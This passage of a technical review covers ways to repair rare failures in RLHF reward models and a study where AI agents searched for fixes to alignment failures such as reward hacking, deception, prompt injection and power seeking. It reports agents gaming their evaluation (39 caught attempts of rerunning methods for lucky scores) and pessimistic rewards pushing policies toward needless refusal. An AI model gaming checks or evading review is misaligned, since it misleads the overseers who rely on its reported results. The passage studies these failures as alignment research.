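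A developer can estimate how much a search has missed by sorting the failures it found into kinds. If 30 out of 100 failures are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next failure found will be of a new kind is about 30%. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. It applies only if the same people keep searching in the same way, so it would not have accounted for the strategies that only the researchers used.

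Searching is also biased towards failures that are easy to write prompts for. Jones and colleagues point out that methods which optimise prompts to cause a behaviour can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because they search the wrong kind of input. People who write prompts by hand face the same two risks. Combining a search with a sample of real requests helps with both, because the sample shows which failures users meet, as long as those failures are common enough to appear in it.

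### Targeted labels against larger models at equal cost

None of these three experiments compares targeted labels with a larger model at equal cost. InstructGPT's feedback wasn't aimed at rare failures. Sparrow's researchers compared versions with and without human feedback, but didn't test a larger model as an alternative to feedback. Ziegler and colleagues held the number of labels and the size of the classifier fixed.

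Equal numbers of labels can also take very different amounts of time to collect. At 13 minutes each, the 4,904 passages from the rewriting tool would have taken more than 1,000 hours to write, not counting the time to check them. In that time, people could have given about 380,000 ordinary labels at ten seconds each, more than double the original training set. It is unknown whether those labels would have helped as much.

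Whether targeted labels are cheaper than a larger reward model depends on how many kinds of failure need repair. If repairing one kind takes 200 examples, and each example takes 26 minutes to find and a minute for each of three people to check, the work takes about 97 hours, or roughly $3,900 at $40 an hour. If a larger reward model would repair all the failures equally well for an extra $400,000, targeted labels would be cheaper for fewer than about 100 kinds of failure.

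Apart from the search time, these figures are hypothetical, but the comparison applies more generally. The cost of targeted labels grows with the number of kinds of failure, unless what the model learns from one kind carries over to others. A larger model costs the same however many failures it fixes, and it can fix some that nobody has found. But it may not fix a particular failure, and it costs more to run for each answer it scores. Failures also take longer to find as a model improves, so later ones cost more to find.

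The benefits of scale and targeted feedback may also depend on each other. If the injury classifier was too small to learn from its targeted labels, a larger one would have learned more from them. A fair experiment would therefore train a small and a large reward model on ordinary labels alone, train another of each size on a mix of ordinary and targeted labels, and count all the human hours and computation used. Evaluators would then need to test the models on new failures found by people who hadn't supplied the training examples, and on a random sample of real prompts large enough to show whether the failures had become less frequent in use.

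## Other ways to repair rare cases

Targeted human feedback directs training at a rare case and also supplies a person's judgement about it. If directing the training matters more than the judgement, developers could save on human labelling by giving existing comparisons more weight, having a language model write new ones, or stating the desired conduct as a rule. Researchers have tested versions of all three, though mostly on groups and failures that aren't very rare.

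### Giving rare comparisons more weight

The cheapest repair is to give each rare comparison more weight in the training loss, so that it influences training as much as many common ones. This requires no new labels and can correct an imbalance, but it can't add information. If a random sample of 100,000 comparisons contains only two relevant ones, the reward model still has only two examples to learn from, however heavily they are weighted.

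Suppose people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time on common prompts and 25% of the time on the rare kind. If the reward model can distinguish the rare prompts from the common ones and has parameters that only the rare prompts affect, its fitted prediction for them is the share of their two labels that favoured the longer answer, which must be 0%, 50% or 100%. The weight lets training reach this prediction sooner but doesn't change it.

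If the reward model's only input is which answer is longer, it has to make the same prediction for all prompts, so the weight does affect that prediction. The table compares equal weights with a weight of about 50,000 on each of the two rare comparisons, which gives them half of the total weight.

| The two rare labels | Chance | Prediction for the longer answer, equal weights | Prediction with half the weight on the two labels |
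|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour the shorter answer | 56% | 70% | 35% |
| One favours each | 38% | 70% | 60% |
| Both favour the longer answer | 6% | 70% | 85% |

With unlimited rare labels at half the weight, the prediction would be 47.5%. Two labels miss this by at least 12 points however they come out, and the error affects every prompt. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative:

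$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 8$$

After reweighting, the 100,000 comparisons give a prediction about as precise as eight comparisons would. If the developer instead collected 200 labels on the rare kind and gave them half the weight, the typical error would fall from 15 points to 1.5.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) raises the same concern about preference data, which often contain so few observations per group that reweighting every group amplifies noise. Its method gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, and limits that extra weight. Extending the method to human preferences is still only a proposal.

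### Training for the worst-performing group

When every group has a reasonable number of comparisons, weights can do more good. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adjust them automatically. They train a policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but minimise the loss on whichever group the policy handles worst:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\, L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\,\max_{\alpha}\, \sum_g \alpha_g\,L_g(\pi)$$

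Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. Each training step samples a comparison, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, and updates the policy using the new weight. Groups whose losses have been high so far therefore gain weight. The prompt includes the group, so the policy can learn to treat groups differently. The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name that Hou and colleagues used.

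In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the researchers also tried fixed weights, inversely proportional to group size. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights came closer to matching the adaptive ones. When the groups were equally large but had different distributions of answers, fixed weights had no effect because they correct for rarity but not for difficulty, while adaptive weights reduced the worst group's loss.

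Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B on survey answers from five countries, treating each country's most popular option as the preferred answer. Adaptive weights improved accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries. The second and fifth groups received most of the weight. If the numbering follows the paper's list, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The largest group was only 2.3 times the size of the smallest, so this experiment provides little evidence about a behaviour that matters on one prompt in 50,000.

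The researchers warn that protecting the worst group can lower average performance. Disagreement among people is also a problem. The lowest achievable log-loss is 0.20 for a group in which 95% of labels agree, but 0.67 for one in which only 60% agree. Training would then keep favouring the second group even after the policy had learned everything it could from that group's labels.

#### Groups of people instead of prompts

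Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study people who want different things from the same prompts. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different tastes, varied the ratio of the groups, and trained a single reward model on each mixture. The last column is calculated from their results and weights each group by its share of the labelers.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Weighted average |
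|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss, but its average accuracy, weighted by group size, is slightly higher than when the groups are equal. A test set with the same mixture as the training data would hide this failure. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the mismatch between the single reward and a group's own reward persists with unlimited data, and that the limit they derive is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

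Their remedy is to fit several reward models. An algorithm assigns each labeler to the model that makes that person's choices most probable, refits each model on its own labelers, and repeats. In the experiments, it had grouped all the labelers correctly after four rounds. The policy then maximises

$$\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, the policy trains on the reward of the group it currently serves worst. For the two groups in the table, its answers beat the starting model's 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. A policy trained against the single ten-to-one reward model won 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. These figures come from 50 prompts, so chance alone could shift each by about seven points, and GPT-4 served as both labeler and judge.

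The result applies only partly to rare prompts. A reward model can learn to treat an unusual prompt differently because the prompt is part of its input, which doesn't include the taste of the person who will judge the answer. Training a separate reward model for each group solves the problem of differing tastes but makes rare prompts harder to handle, because each model learns from fewer comparisons.

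Later work also separates groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also trains rewards separately and reports smaller gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each answer by its own group's standards during policy training instead of reweighting samples. *TPO* (2026) extends robust training to differences in where people use the model. Telling a reward model whose preferences to apply seems not to be enough. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that such prompting didn't fix this.

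### Lowering scores where comparisons are scarce

A pessimistic reward model deals with rare cases by trusting its own scores less. Zhu and colleagues showed in theory that this can prevent a policy from choosing answers that look good only by luck, and Xu and colleagues proposed a pessimistic reward model for language models in 2025. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty $b$ from the score:

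$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - c\,b(x, y)$$

In a hypothetical case, an unusual answer scores 5 with an uncertainty of 2, while a familiar refusal scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With $c = 2$, the adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.6, so the policy learns to refuse. Refusing is right only if the unusual answer didn't deserve its 5, and pessimism doesn't reveal whether it did. If labels on similar answers confirm the score and halve the uncertainty, the unusual answer's adjusted score rises to 3.0, and the policy learns to prefer it. Pessimism can therefore limit the damage from rare errors until people label them, but it makes the policy too cautious on rare prompts.

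The penalty also has no effect if every answer to a rare prompt is equally unfamiliar, since subtracting the same amount from each score doesn't change their order. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related obstacle for the many algorithms that train the policy on an answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The advantages in a group add up to zero whatever parameters the reward model has, so optimizing the policy for the worst possible sum provides no training signal.

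The paper instead takes the worst case for each answer separately, over a range of reward model parameters. For example, if two answers each have an estimated advantage of +1.0, but one could be as low as +0.3 and the other only as low as +0.9, they count as +0.3 and +0.9. This reduces the influence of judgements that depend on poorly determined parameters.

*DARC* (2026) applies similar caution to disagreement among people. The policy picks an answer using both the average preference for each candidate and how much preferences vary. This may avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, but it doesn't show what a small group would prefer.

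### Stretching a small set of labels

In synthetic comparisons, a language model writes the answers, the labels or both. Liu and colleagues found that filtering by language models alone barely helped their reward models. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) keeps the human labels and uses a language model to generate the reasoning behind them.

The method first teaches a language model to reason in writing. For each human comparison, the model then writes several judgements without being told which answer the person preferred. Judgements that match the person's preference count as correct and the rest as wrong. The researchers pair every correct judgement on a comparison with every wrong one, so two correct and three wrong judgements yield six training pairs.

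A pair counts for more if the model was confident in both judgements. Confidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model finds its own text. Confident correct judgements get a grade $g^+$ of 2 and others 1, while confident wrong ones get a grade $g^-$ of −2 and others −1. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \log\big(1 + e^{\,a\,|g^+ - g^-|}\big)$$

where $a$ is an adjustable constant. With $a = 1$, two confident judgements have a weight of 4.0 and two unconfident ones 2.1. Training therefore concentrates on confident mistakes, which active selection can miss.

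The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on 3,000 general comparisons and, separately, on 3,000 medical ones. The table gives accuracy.

| Test | Untrained Llama 3 as judge | Bradley-Terry model, 3,000 comparisons | GFRIEND, same comparisons | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 65.0% | 61.2% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.9% | 46.7% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.4% | 44.2% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
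| Medical questions | 51.0% | 68.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

GFRIEND's large advantage over the Bradley-Terry model on the general tests is partly due to a weak baseline. The Bradley-Terry model scored below 50% on two of them, worse than guessing and worse than the language model it started from. GFRIEND scored six to fifteen points higher than untrained Llama 3 on the general tests.

The medical result is stronger evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model learned something there and GFRIEND still did 15 points better. With 500 validation comparisons, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though GFRIEND's two-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be. Removing either the sampled judgements or the graded weights reduced GFRIEND's accuracy from 83.9% to between 66% and 68%, no better than the Bradley-Terry model.

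The medical set is an example of targeted data, since the researchers mostly restricted it to one specialty. GFRIEND got more use out of its 3,000 comparisons, but the method would be much less reliable with only two. If a comparison is labelled wrongly, GFRIEND marks sound judgements of it as mistakes and repeats the error in several training pairs. It also needs a language model that can sometimes reach the right verdict on its own.

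### Writing down the desired conduct

People can also state what a good answer should do, instead of leaving a reward model to infer it from comparisons. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) apply general rules about safe conduct, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. In a simple version, the result is added to the reward model's score:

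$$r_{\text{total}}(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\,c_i(x, y)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight.

In Das and colleagues' example, the reward model scores the worse answer to the unusual prompt 11.5 points above the better one. A rule that only the better answer satisfies would correct the ranking if its weight were above 11.5. This requires no comparison on that prompt, and the same rule would work on every similar prompt. But a weight that large would also override the reward model wherever else the rule applied, so the rule must be worded to exclude the prompts on which it would be wrong.

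How well a rule works on rare prompts depends on how well the checker can apply it to them. For example, to apply "Correct the false premise", the checker must detect that the premise is false. Retrieval may supply the missing fact. For less clear-cut rules, the checker may need labelled examples, as Sparrow's rule model did. Rubrics can also omit the most important criteria, so *Chasing the Tail* refined its rubrics by comparing strong answers.

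### Letting a program check the answer

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer against a known solution or run tests on the code. This check is just as accurate for unusual problems and doesn't need a reward model to generalise to them, so it avoids the problem of scarce comparisons. Most of the behaviour in this field, such as how to answer an ambiguous request or when to refuse, can't be checked this way.

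Even a perfect check can't teach the policy an answer that it almost never writes. Suppose that a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and trains on groups of 16 answers. The chance that all 16 fail is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{16} \approx 99.84\%$$

Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. On average, the policy would have to generate about 625 groups before one contained a solution. A worked solution from a person could avoid nearly all of that computation.

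*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that this way of estimating advantages is also biased when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and corrects the bias by accounting for the problem's difficulty. Its experiments mainly cover mathematics and code. It leaves for later work how to learn from groups in which every answer is wrong and how to estimate difficulty when the checking program makes mistakes.

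### AI agents that look for a repair

In the methods described so far, a developer chooses and tunes the repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an earlier system that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Both projects came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

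For each of ten failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw its scores before proposing another. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents trained the models directly, and most of their methods used the model's own outputs as training data, so the study is about repairing policies rather than reward models.

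Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They took the geometric mean of these values, which gives uneven repairs a lower score. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The table shows the best method for each failure and the number of ideas from human researchers that the study tested.

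| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the agents | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 |
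| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | none |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | none |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | none |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 4 |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly did better in test conversations run by Petri, a tool that uses a language model to invent situations and provoke the failure. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the repair didn't generalise.

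The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model scored clearly worse on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. According to the appendix by Chen and colleagues, that test could miss losses of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, but ten out of ten would be very unlikely if the methods had no effect, so the repairs probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

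#### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Together they submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

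Anthropic doesn't regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. On deception, the average human idea closed 20% of the gap, but the agents' best method scored only 20% better than the best human idea. The researchers picture people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

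#### A repair with 2,400 examples

In a further experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands of human or synthetic comparisons, or more.

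This is the best evidence here that a small amount of targeted data can repair a known failure without a human label on each example. But the agents optimised for the same kind of Petri test that measured their success, and the early model had already received some training on good conduct. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, while the released model's training served many other purposes.

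### What people still have to do

None of the ten failures was rare in testing. Chen and colleagues used only models that scored below 90% on every benchmark for the failure, to leave room for improvement. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would not have qualified. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and without one the agents have nothing to optimise. Weighting requires somebody to define the group, unless an algorithm can infer it from people's choices, and a rule requires somebody to foresee the case it covers. Pessimism can help with a weak spot that nobody has identified, but only if the uncertainty estimate is high there.

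People also have to decide what counts as correct. In GFRIEND, human labels sort the sampled judgements. When people write a rubric or a checking program, they make that decision in its criteria or tests, so one person's mistake can affect every answer it scores. The automated researchers relied on benchmarks that people had written, and Chen and colleagues validated each one by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. If 11% of a benchmark's items were faulty, a sample of 25 would include none of the faulty items about one time in 20.

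Checking the result may be the hardest part to hand over to agents. The agents' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents optimise their work against human review, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A benchmark avoids this risk only for the failures it measures.

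Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered rare failure into a realistic test. Agents could then search for a repair without waiting for a large set of human labels, though somebody would still have to notice the behaviour and recognise it as a failure.
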